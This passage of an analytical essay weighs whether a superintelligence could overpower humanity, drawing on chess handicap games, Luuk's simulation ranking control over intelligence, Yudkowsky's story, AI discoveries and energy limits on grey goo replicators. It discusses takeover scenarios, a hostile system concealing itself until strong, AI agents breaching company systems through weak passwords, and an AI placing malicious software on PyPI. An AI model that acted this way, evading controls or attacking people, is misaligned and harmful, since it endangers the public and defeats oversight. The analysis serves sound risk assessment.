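Superior skill also counts for less when the position is locked. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur, played 14 fast games against Leela, starting each with an extra rook. He lost nine and drew five. In three of the draws, he blocked the board with pawns and then mostly moved his king or a knight back and forth, for about 100 moves in the longest game, and Leela could not break through. McShane describes a 2025 game in which Leela gave up its queen to set up a similar blockade against Stockfish. Stockfish rated its position as almost certainly winning, though people can readily see that it could not break through, and the game was drawn.

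In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that some positions are lost no matter how intelligent the player is. He says that even a weak player with a full set of chess pieces will beat a superintelligence that has only a king and pawns, by trading piece for piece. A solution nobody has found may not exist. He adds that numbers and starting positions matter more in complicated games. In the strategy game StarCraft, he suggests, a 30-second head start would probably let great human players beat a superintelligence consistently. A superintelligence trying to conquer the world alone, against all of humanity, would be in a far worse position.

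Hoel is surely right about the king and pawns, and anyone who claims that intelligence always finds a way has to account for that example. But it doesn't show how much missing material skill can overcome, and people have misjudged that limit even in chess, despite centuries of study. Hoel gives no match results for StarCraft. A reader of titotal's post points out that people regularly beat computer opponents in strategy games even when the computer gets extra resources, which suggests that complexity can also favour skill.

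Hoel also asks how a system that can't forecast next week's weather could conquer the world. One reader answers that a plan may work whatever the weather, and notes that Hoel denies only that anyone could win *consistently*. A strategy that fails nine times in ten would still be dangerous if the tenth attempt led to catastrophe.

### How chess differs from a real conflict

A sensible person can play tic-tac-toe without leaving a weakness to exploit, but nobody plays chess that well, and real conflicts offer many more ways to go wrong. titotal acknowledges that secrets, betrayal and new technology would favour the more intelligent side. A reader objects that a hostile system would not reveal itself while it was weakest, so people might not know that a conflict had begun. But the system would also lack information, perhaps about who was watching it or which machines people could switch off.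 AI agents in 2026 badly misjudged their surroundings.

Chess players take turns, which protects the slower one. Outside chess, a system that thinks and acts quickly could do many things before people responded once, and the Leela results suggest that people use a large advantage poorly when hurried. But physical work slows both sides down, so a plan that depends on building machines or moving goods gives people some of the time to think that Benjamin had.

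The sides in a real conflict can also gain resources after it starts. A superintelligence might invent tools or recruit allies, while people could call on experts, armies and other AI systems. Another of Hoel's readers thinks people are more likely to hand over their decisions to AI because it decides well, which would give up their material advantage before any conflict began.

Practice is harder to get outside chess. Leela's developers could generate hundreds of thousands of lopsided games, and its opponents could lose dozens of times without harm. Neither a superintelligence nor the people opposing it would have a comparable record of real conflicts to learn from. The superintelligence might practice in simulations, but its model of people could be wrong. The people opposing it might get only one attempt.

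Gillen thinks playing Leela is a good exercise for anyone who expects structural advantages to beat intelligence, but he does not think it settles whether people can safely use powerful AI under tight restrictions. He worries that people might not be able to tell good AI research from research that only looks good, and that they might keep training more capable systems despite signs of danger.

Chess also differs from a real conflict in how losses count. A player who captures six pieces and then loses the game gets no credit for them, and the winner's lost pieces return to the board for the next game. People who defeat a dangerous system after it has wrecked a power grid still have to live without the grid. Showing that humanity would win such a conflict therefore does not establish an upper limit on the harm.

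## A simulation of discovery: how much intelligence helps when tests take time

Leela's developers could train it on hundreds of thousands of lopsided games because a computer can finish a game of chess in seconds. A chemist who wants to know whether a new compound is poisonous has to make it, give it to animals and wait, and a cleverer chemist would have to wait just as long. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated thousands of searches by agents of differing ability to find out how much intelligence speeds up discovery when every idea needs such a test. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu in Estonia, concludes that restricting what an AI system knows and can do matters more for safety than limiting its intelligence.

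### Impact as a sum of three terms

Luuk writes a system's impact on the world as

impact = IKC + KC + C,

where I, K and C are scores between 0 and 1 for intelligence, knowledge and control. Knowledge and control mean much the same as in the opening section, though Luuk counts breaking into a database to learn more as a gain in control. Intelligence is relative. Of two systems with the same knowledge and computing budget, the more intelligent one is the one whose ideas more often pass a test.

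The term C is the effect of control alone. Luuk's example is a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm without understanding economics or public health. KC is the effect of following a known procedure, as a technician does with a checklist. IKC is the effect of discovering something new and acting on it. Because IKC is a product, it is zero if any factor is zero. A genius locked in a cell without a pen, a phone or visitors has no effect on anyone outside. Luuk argues that Archimedes, though brilliant, could never have found the theory of relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the nineteenth-century measurements of light that prompted it.

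The sum factors into C(1 + K + IK), so doubling control doubles the impact. Raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases the impact by at most half (from 2C to 3C, when knowledge is complete). The formula therefore ranks control above intelligence before any evidence is considered. Luuk calls it an accounting device, not a calibrated law. It makes sense for C to multiply every term, because a system that can't act has no effect, but there is no similar reason to give the three terms equal weight.

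The scores also describe a single moment, but an intelligent system may use its intelligence to gain knowledge and control. Luuk deals with this by listing what a superintelligent system would need to cause a catastrophe on purpose within a couple of weeks. It would need to have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, turn it into control quickly, and then misuse that control quickly. If any of these steps takes months, people have time to respond.

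### A formula for the speed-up

Suppose a researcher has a pile of ideas to test, and a share r of them would work. With probability b, the researcher picks the best idea in the pile. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and hits on a working idea with probability r. The chance that the next test succeeds is

p = b + (1 − b)r,

and the average number of tests needed for a success is 1/p. If one researcher picks the best idea with probability b₁ and another with probability b₂, and their tests take equally long, the first is faster by a factor of

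M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r].

Luuk's "superintelligent" agent has b₁ = 0.9 and the "regular" agent has b₂ = 0.1. If half of all ideas work, M is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, because even a careless researcher soon finds one that works. If 1% work, M is 0.901/0.109, or about 8.3. As r, the share of ideas that work, shrinks towards zero, M approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9 but never exceeds it.

Luuk stresses that this ceiling is the same however difficult the task is, which is true only because the simulation keeps b fixed. Even when only one idea in a million works, the regular researcher picks it one time in ten. Real problems, though, are often hard because people almost never think of the right thing to try. If the regular researcher's chance fell to one in 10,000 on a hard problem, the ceiling would be 9,000. Nobody has measured b for people or for a superintelligence, so the 9 is just the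 ratio of two numbers Luuk chose.

Protein design offers a rough real-world comparison. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports Anthropic's figures from August, in which 354 of 1,320 proteins Claude designed (27%) succeeded in laboratory tests. The typical rate in other projects is 10 to 15%, so Claude needed roughly half as many tests per success, though those projects' targets may have been easier or harder.

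### Results of the 3,000 runs

In the simulation, an agent faces 100 yes-or-no ideas. Adopting an idea raises or lowers a score by an amount that depends on some of the other ideas. The agent can test some ideas only after confirming others, much as a chemist can't test a drug before somebody has worked out how to make it. Most scenarios also include hundreds of ideas that never change the score. The agent tests one idea at a time and keeps it if the score rises. The simulation measures how long the agent takes to make every gain it can reach.

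A test takes 1 time unit in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. Two scenarios add gates, meaning that ten ideas on which many others depend also require authorisation. This makes them take 20 times as long to test in the digital case and 5 times as long in the physical case. Luuk ran six scenarios 100 times at each of five levels of b, for 3,000 runs.

| Scenario | Known at start | Useless ideas | Average time, b = 0.1 | Average time, b = 0.9 | Speed-up |
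|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 300 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 900 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with gates | 10% | 900 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 900 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with gates | 10% | 900 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The speed-ups range from 1.8 to 8.9, all below the ceiling. "Connecting the dots" and "Disaster waiting to happen" differ only in the 300 useless ideas. Adding them raised the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, almost entirely because the regular agent wasted time on them, while the superintelligent agent took about as long as before. Luuk concludes that a large speed-up need not mean rapid progress, since the slower agent may just have been very slow.

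An agent that always picks the best idea (b = 1) needed 9.4 time units in the digital scenario and 902 in the physical one. It ran about nine tests in both, but Luuk set each physical test to take 100 times as long. The gap therefore follows from that assumption, which is reasonable for much of science. If a project needs n discoveries, and each requires its own test of length τ that can start only after the previous one ends, nobody can finish the project in less than nτ.

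Luuk argues that gates hinder a superintelligent agent most. In the digital scenario, gates made the superintelligent agent take about 4.9 times as long and the regular one only 1.6 times as long. But they added less time for the superintelligent agent (41 units) than for the regular one (56 units), and the superintelligent agent still finished far earlier. The simulation also didn't allow any agent, however intelligent, to get around a gate. Real gates can fail, as they did in 2026 when AI agents got into company systems through weak passwords. Luuk replies that an attacker must find a flaw, have the means to exploit it and act before anyone responds, and that whether this is possible depends on the system. That is true, but it means somebody has to check each system.

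The simulation does not support the ranking in the paper's title. Adding gates to the physical scenario made the superintelligent agent take 1.9 times as long, whereas lowering its intelligence, b, from 0.9 to 0.1 made it take 8.9 times as long. Limiting intelligence also caused the longer delay in the digital scenario. Luuk acknowledges that lowering intelligence slows progress substantially, but defends the ranking with sensible arguments that don't come from the 3,000 runs. One is that if a system is improving itself very quickly, nobody can reduce its intelligence in time, and if it is improving slowly, there is also time for restrictions on control and knowledge to work. The others are that developers want capable systems and that a less intelligent system can still do harm if it has enough control.

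### What the simulated agents could not do

The agent that always picked the best idea took only 2 to 11% less time than the superintelligent agent. Luuk infers that further intelligence would add little. But the agents could use their intelligence only to choose the next idea from a list, and research involves more than that.

They could not invent a faster test. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption, and argues that a new method must itself go through slow tests before anyone can rely on it. That is right, but the method has to go through them only once. If a project needs 20 discoveries and each requires a 100-day test, the testing takes 2,000 days. A researcher who first spends 300 days developing a 10-day test will finish in 500. Adaptyv Bio, the laboratory that tested Claude's proteins, notes that automation is making the same experiments faster and cheaper.

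The agents could also learn only a yes or no about one idea at a time. Suppose one of 1,000 bottles contains a poison that takes a week to act. Someone who tests one bottle after another may need years. A cleverer person numbers the bottles in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. A drop from each bottle goes into the first mixture if its first digit is 1, into the second if its second digit is 1, and so on. All ten mixtures are tested at once, and after a week the pattern of poisonous and harmless ones gives the number of the bottle. Better design can save hundreds of weeks of waiting even though the poison acts no faster.

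Thinking takes no time in the simulation, so a machine gains nothing by thinking faster than a person. The agents also can't reason from old data to new conclusions, a limitation Luuk acknowledges. He argues that a conclusion reached by reasoning becomes knowledge only after an experiment confirms it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but did not detect it until 2012.

An actor does not need knowledge in this strict sense to do something drastic. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the complete design, because its physicists trusted their calculations and their measurements of the parts. Someone willing to act without being sure that something works can skip slow tests and move faster, with a greater risk of failure or an accident.

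Luuk names two exceptions to the argument that discovery in the physical world takes time. In purely digital settings, such as automated money transfers or changes to cloud computers, an agent may be able to test ideas and gain control within minutes. Luuk therefore recommends adding physical delays, such as a key that somebody has to turn. The other exception is an unintended catastrophe, such as an experiment that sets off a self-sustaining process. The makers of CFCs, for example, damaged the ozone layer without meaning to, by producing a good refrigerant.

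An agent that chooses tests badly may even be more likely to cause accidents of this kind than one that chooses well. In the physical scenario, the regular agent ran about 88 tests and the superintelligent one about 10. If each test had an independent 0.1% chance of setting off a disaster, the total risk would be about 8.4% for the regular agent and 1% for the superintelligent one. The superintelligent agent would lose this advantage if it used the time it saved to run nine times as many projects.

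### What a falling apple reveals about gravity

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) illustrates the view that a superintelligence would need far fewer observations than people do. In a world where geniuses are common, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries about one bit a second. The flickering stops after about seven weeks, and its 4,194,304 bits form a picture. People study it for ten years before the next one arrives. After several pictures they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. They eventually persuade the senders, who think slowly and are not very bright, to give them internet access, and they get laboratories in the senders' world to make the parts for tiny machines. This takes humanity half a billion years, which is three days for the senders.

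Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that the data limits what can be inferred, because each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But this limit is generous, since twenty bits can be enough to single out one of a million equally likely hypotheses, and four million bits could distinguish between so many hypotheses that their number has more than a million digits.

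The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replies that most of those bits would be irrelevant. The first few frames show a lot, perhaps that objects exist and accelerate, but frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A video of two falling apples would seem to count against Newton's theory that masses attract each other, because the apples fall side by side without visibly moving closer together.

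The attraction exists but is far too weak to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of this distance, apparently after forgetting to divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. To measure this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts.

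Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is harder still. The classic evidence was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the slight bending of starlight as it passes the Sun. By Bayes' rule,

odds afterwards = odds before × P(video | Einstein) / P(video | Newton).

For an apple falling in a room, the two theories' predictions differ by at most about one part in a billion, which no webcam can detect. The video is therefore equally probable under both theories, so watching it doesn't change the odds between them for any observer, however intelligent. Yudkowsky himself notes that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with.

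titotal also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and asks how a superintelligence could deduce relativity from them. Both turn out to be computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity.

titotal reads Yudkowsky as claiming that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely. The story claims only that it would be one hypothesis under consideration, possibly ranked below Newton's. A sufficiently inventive mind might well get that far, since mathematicians had developed the necessary geometry before Einstein used it. But a list of possible theories is of little use for building anything until observations pick one out. Even in the story, people check their guesses against each new picture and later learn a great deal from the senders' own physics papers.

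People also misjudge which observations are informative. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about 30 years, astronomers were working it out from dark lines in the spectrum of starlight. The information had been arriving every night, but nobody could interpret it until chemists had heated known elements in a laboratory and recorded their lines.

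As titotal acknowledges, no real AI would be limited to a few frames. It would start with much of what people have written down, including the results of centuries of experiments. How much it could achieve without new experiments depends on how much people have missed in those records.

### Mathematical proofs and a new enzyme

Mathematics requires no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Among the AI results of 2026, Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can become infinite in a finite time. They also list a Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI's systems. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that every month AI agents are solving several of the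 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which had been open for decades. It adds that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where checking a result is relatively fast.

This matches Luuk's view of where progress is quickest, but a ceiling of 9 looks too low for mathematics. A machine that takes a week to solve a problem that has been open for 40 years is about 2,000 times as fast as people. The comparison is unfair to people, since few may have worked on the problem and a company can run thousands of copies of a machine. Still, if mathematicians picked the right idea one time in ten, the problem would not have stayed open for 40 years.

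Luuk treats mathematics as an exception and points out that a theorem gives no physical control until somebody builds something with it. Flaws in software can give control much more directly. Genewein and colleagues describe an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it. An attacker who found the same flaws could have used them without waiting for slow experiments.

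Biology falls somewhere in between, because its databases hold many experimental results that nobody has fully examined. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that databases of genetic sequences double in size every four years. Standard software finds only the features it has been told to look for. Human experts can spot other oddities, but they can't read billions of entries.

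Yoon and colleagues at Anthropic used AI agents to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input on a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. They scored 3,564 candidate families and sent 19 reports to people. While reading raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, one agent noticed "by eye" a long series of repeats beside an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that much of modern gene editing is based on.

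Laboratory tests showed that the virus makes a set of short RNA molecules from the repeats. When Anthropic announced the discovery on 23 September, it had not shown that the enzyme was active or connected to those molecules. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), last revised in late October, still describes the function as unknown. By then, the time since the announcement was about 40 times the length of the search. This fits Luuk's claim that experiments set the pace, although the delay also depends on how many people were working on the question. Anthropic had to build its own laboratory for this kind of research.

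The search may also have relied less on intelligence than it first appears. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched work his group had already shared with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't see them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If hints did reach the agents, some of their speed came from knowledge. By Luuk's definition, measuring their intelligence would require comparing them with searchers who had the same knowledge, and nobody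 has reported such a comparison.

Amdahl's law, a formula that computer engineers use, shows how much a fast search can help a whole project. If searching and thinking take up a share f of the project's time, and a machine does that part s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

Even infinitely fast thinking only doubles a project's speed if experiments take half the time, but it can make the project ten times as fast if they take a tenth.

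### Institutions and the pace of change

A discovery that has passed its tests may still take years to reach anyone. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

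Their main example is medicine. Some people expect a superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are a bottleneck but think the sceptics give up too soon. They ask what prevents computer simulations from replacing some of the testing, and how regulators could change their procedures.

The COVID-19 vaccines show why both questions matter. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. A perfect designer would have saved only a few days of those eleven months. But institutions, under pressure, shortened the process a great deal. Vaccines had usually taken years, and this one took less than one because companies and regulators overlapped stages that normally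 follow one another and governments paid for production before the results were in.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the opposing view, that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after arriving, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, partly because millions of households and firms had to adopt them. A company or government that let AI systems run its own laboratories and factories would not have to wait for everyone else, and fear of falling behind could push its rivals to do the same. Its experiments would still take time, but it could cut many of the meetings and approvals between them.

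A better reply, when assessing risk, is that harm often requires nobody's approval. Regulators must authorise a vaccine before doctors can give it to the public, but no institution had to approve the malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 put on PyPI. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call society's resilience to harm the most neglected defence against AI risks.

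## Self-replicating machines: what energy and heat say about the worst case

A machine that could build copies of itself from the material around it could multiply without a factory or customers. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler described bacteria-sized machines that would assemble things molecule by molecule. He warned that tough ones able to consume almost anything could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", perhaps after a simple laboratory accident. People call this the grey goo problem.

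The idea later appeared in arguments about superintelligence. Yudkowsky has suggested that a hostile superintelligence might build diamond-like "bacteria" that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, get into people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what it could do. He fears a deliberate attack by a very capable designer rather than the uncontrolled accident Drexler feared. In both cases, the machines would need energy to copy themselves and would have to get rid of the heat.

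### Why doubling alone misleads

Suppose the first machine weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, about as much as a bacterium, and its descendants eventually weigh 10¹⁵ kilograms in total, roughly the mass of carbon in all living things. The total mass has then grown by a factor of 10³⁰, which takes about 100 doublings. At one doubling an hour, this takes just over four days.

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, found even shorter times before he considered any limits. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that the smallest workable machine would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If M₀ is the starting mass and τ the copying time, the mass after a time t is

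M = M₀ e^(t/τ).

This gives just over two hours to use up all the carbon in living things. The formula assumes that every finished part helps with copying immediately. If each machine has to be complete before it starts copying, 2 replaces e in the formula and the time rises to about three hours.

The same arithmetic applies to bacteria, the fastest of which divide every 15 to 20 minutes. A single bacterium whose descendants kept dividing every 20 minutes would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This hasn't happened in more than three billion years of bacterial life because bacteria run out of food, poison themselves with waste or get eaten.

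Nearly all of the growth also comes at the end. After 50 of the 100 doublings, the machines would weigh about a kilogram. In the last hour they would have to produce 5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of new machines. If each kilogram took 100 megajoules to make, they would use energy about 80 times as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

### The limit set by heat

Drexler estimates that building carbon-rich materials takes 100 megajoules per kilogram with methods that make no special effort to save energy. Most of that energy would end up as heat. Living matter would be useful to a self-replicating machine because it supplies both carbon and fuel. Ordinary rock contains very little usable energy, so the machines could not consume their way down through the planet. At most, they could use sunlight to work on the surface.

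The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and a warmer surface radiates more. Freitas balanced the two sides with the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P_machines + P_sun = 4πR²εσT⁴.

P is power, R is the Earth's radius, T is its surface temperature in kelvins, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, and ε measures how well the surface radiates (1 is perfect, and Freitas used 0.97). Heat escapes too slowly here for the machines to keep up their pace, whereas the argument against igniting the air was that heat would escape too fast for the reaction to continue.

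Freitas calculated the shortest time that the last doubling could take by dividing the energy it requires by the extra power the planet could radiate at a given temperature.

| Average surface temperature | At 100 MJ per kg | At 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47 °C | 46 days | 1 hour |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The formula leaves out the greenhouse effect, so it gives an average temperature of 8 °C without any machines. The first row therefore represents 4 °C of warming. The last column assumes chemistry that wastes almost no energy. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and thought early machines were unlikely to do much better than natural enzymes. Plants and other photosynthetic organisms use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture.

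The machines could therefore keep the planet cool only by working slowly. Freitas took the boiling point of water as a practical limit on temperature because living things would boil and become harder for the machines to use. People would die at much lower temperatures, so staying below this limit would not save them.

### Checking the 20 months

Freitas's best-known conclusion is that the machines would need about 20 months to finish if they warmed the Earth by about 4 °C. A simple check using his formula gives a warming of about 0.8 °C instead. Making 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines at 100 megajoules per kilogram takes 10²³ joules. Over 20 months, that is about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ watts, roughly 100 times the power humanity uses today but only about 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

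The difference arises because he multiplied the 100 megajoules by the mass of all living matter, 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, although only about 23% of that mass is carbon. This gives 5 × 10²³ joules and a power of about 10¹⁶ watts.

The 20 months also cover only the last doubling. Once heat sets the pace, the machines can add only a fixed mass per day, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the last takes a time t, the whole heat-limited phase takes

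t + t/2 + t/4 + … = 2t,

or about 40 months. But if the finished machines weigh only 10¹⁵ kilograms, and the planet still warms by 4 °C, the same phase takes about four months.

The shorter figure is better for a worst case. By Freitas's own estimate, burning all living matter would release only about 10²³ joules, so the machines could not get five times as much energy from their food. They could get the rest from sunlight, but most of that sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. The real climate would also differ from the formula because the oceans would delay the warming and extra water vapour would eventually increase it.

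Even with the shorter figure, the process would take much longer than four days. Machines that doubled every hour would reach the heat limit of 10¹⁶ watts after about 88 hours, when they weighed some 360 million tonnes. The limit would then stretch the remaining doublings from half a day to four months.

The machines' heat would reveal them, and Freitas recommended using satellites to monitor the Earth's whole surface for unexplained hot spots. But the warning might be short. When the machines gave off one gigawatt of heat, as much as a large power station, they would weigh only 36 tonnes in total. If they doubled every hour, they would reach the planetary limit 23 hours later.

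### Distance, scarce elements and regrowth

Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need more than three weeks to reach the far side of the Earth from one laboratory. This limits the spread from an accident much more than from an attack, because an attacker could release the machines in many places. With 10,000 evenly spaced starting points, the time falls to about six hours.

Crowding slows growth as well. In a dense colony, only the machines at the edge can reach fresh food, like mould on bread. If the edge advances at a constant speed, the colony's area grows with the square of the time, which is far slower than doubling at regular intervals.

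The machines would also need the right elements. The designs that Freitas examined contained up to 8% sulphur by weight, but the human body, which he used to represent living matter, contains only about 0.2%. A machine might have to process about 40 times its own weight in living matter to get enough sulphur, and copying would take up to 41 times as long. Heat is a stronger limit, because choosing other materials could ease the shortage but would not change how fast a planet radiates heat.

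Plants would grow back in the meantime. Freitas estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year to outpace regrowth.

### Cases that heat does not catch

One scenario Freitas examined should have made him less confident in his conclusion that vigilant monitoring could detect all of them early. In it, machines float in the air and use sunlight to build copies of themselves from its gases, which would add little heat. He calculated that if the machines were already well spread out, they could block the sun in about two days. He thought instruments could detect 1% dimming, but full coverage would follow only three and a half hours later. More sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning, and he thought the floating machines would be very difficult to design.

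Once detected, the machines would still have to be stopped. Freitas's defence consists largely of other tiny robots, built in advance, that would hunt down the replicators. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he thinks countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that such a defence would itself be dangerous.

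Early readers raised similar doubts. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate full of generalities, but had several concerns about the paper. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a reply on the same mailing list, argued that more conventional weapons made with nanotechnology would come first, and that people would have to survive an arms race with those weapons before anyone could turn the biosphere to dust. Even a flawless paper, on this argument, would not show a safe path to the technology.

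### Factories that cannot forage

Drexler (2004) came to see the runaway replicator as a distraction, writing in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that fear of grey goo had hampered public debate. He added that systems that do not copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things with molecular precision. A factory can rely on a power cable and deliveries of purified chemicals, whereas a free-living replicator has to find and digest its own food and carry the equipment and instructions for doing so.

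Drexler and Chris Phoenix also argued that a machine could not easily feed on everything, because natural materials are too varied. University of Toronto Magazine illustrates this with the chemical difference between a dandelion and a lion. Freitas agreed that such machines were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident, and thought that simpler ones that fed on a single uniform material, such as road asphalt, posed the greater near-term risk.

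These are good reasons to doubt Drexler's original scenario of a laboratory accident. Nobody trying to make better computer chips would need a machine that can digest a forest. These reasons are weaker grounds for dismissing a deliberate attack, because an attacker may want the features that a manufacturer would leave out.

### Can anyone build such a machine?

Drexler and Smalley argued over whether such machines were feasible in letters published by *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, objected that arms made of atoms would be too bulky to control every atom in a reaction ("fat fingers") and that the atoms would stick to them ("sticky fingers"). He wrote that controlling a reaction takes "something very much like an enzyme". The online discussion *grey goo is unlikely* cites this passage against Yudkowsky's scenario. Drexler replied that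 enzymes build molecules with precision and without such fingers, and that his machines would not need them either.

Researchers who tried to put the idea into practice made slow progress. titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) reviews a project that Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle began in the early 2000s to build diamond-like structures by pushing molecules together mechanically. In one of the project's simulations, a germanium-tipped tool failed in four out of five attempts to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The only experimental partner, the physicist Philip Moriarty, spent ten months working with diamond, got a few blurred images, and switched to silicon. titotal guessed that, at the rate of research in 2023, self-copying nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if possible at all.

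Part of this picture is out of date. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method in which molecules standing on a surface serve as both the microscope's probes and its tools. The team, at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, includes Freitas and Merkle.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms on silicon, with success in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). The researchers arranged nine pairs in an X. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

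The same company can also remove atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool redesigned with a carbon atom in place of a germanium atom removed silicon atoms in all 163 attempts. The team used such tools to carve patterns by removing about 10 atoms in sequence.

These results undercut titotal's remark that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, although the surface was silicon, not diamond. But they are still very far from a replicator. At a 93% success rate per placement, a run of nine has about an even chance of having no errors, and a run of 100 has about one chance in 1,400. Freitas's smallest machine has 70 million atoms. Cowie and colleagues also worked at four degrees above absolute zero, and their microscope cannot build any part of itself.

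The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised an objection more relevant to worries about superintelligence in the comments on titotal's post. He asked whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years. His "wild guess" was a 50% chance of something like a very powerful nanofactory, and only a 5% chance that diamond-like material would be involved.

titotal put the chance that a diamond-like nanofactory is possible at all between 0 and 10%, but was more than 95% confident that *some* self-replicating thing more impressive than bacteria is possible. They disagreed mainly about speed. titotal expected experiments to hold the work up, for the reasons that slow other laboratory science. Kokotajlo thought that superintelligences with a cooperative country behind them could build an automated laboratory in a year or two. Neither had any way to measure how many experiments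 the problem needs.

Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out that softer machines, built without stiff, diamond-like parts, would depend on molecules drifting into place and on steps that sometimes fail. They would therefore need constant repair and would end up resembling living cells.

### Replicators that already exist

Living cells already feed, power and copy themselves, which nobody has worked out how to make machines do. They also show that a limit on converting the biosphere does not limit harm. In the first half of the twentieth century, a fungus killed billions of American chestnut trees while turning only a tiny part of them into fungus. If a microbe needed a gram of itself in each body to kill every person on Earth, the total would be about 8,000 tonnes. Even at 100 megajoules per kilogram, making that much would take only as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in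 five thousandths of a second, and no satellite would detect the heat.

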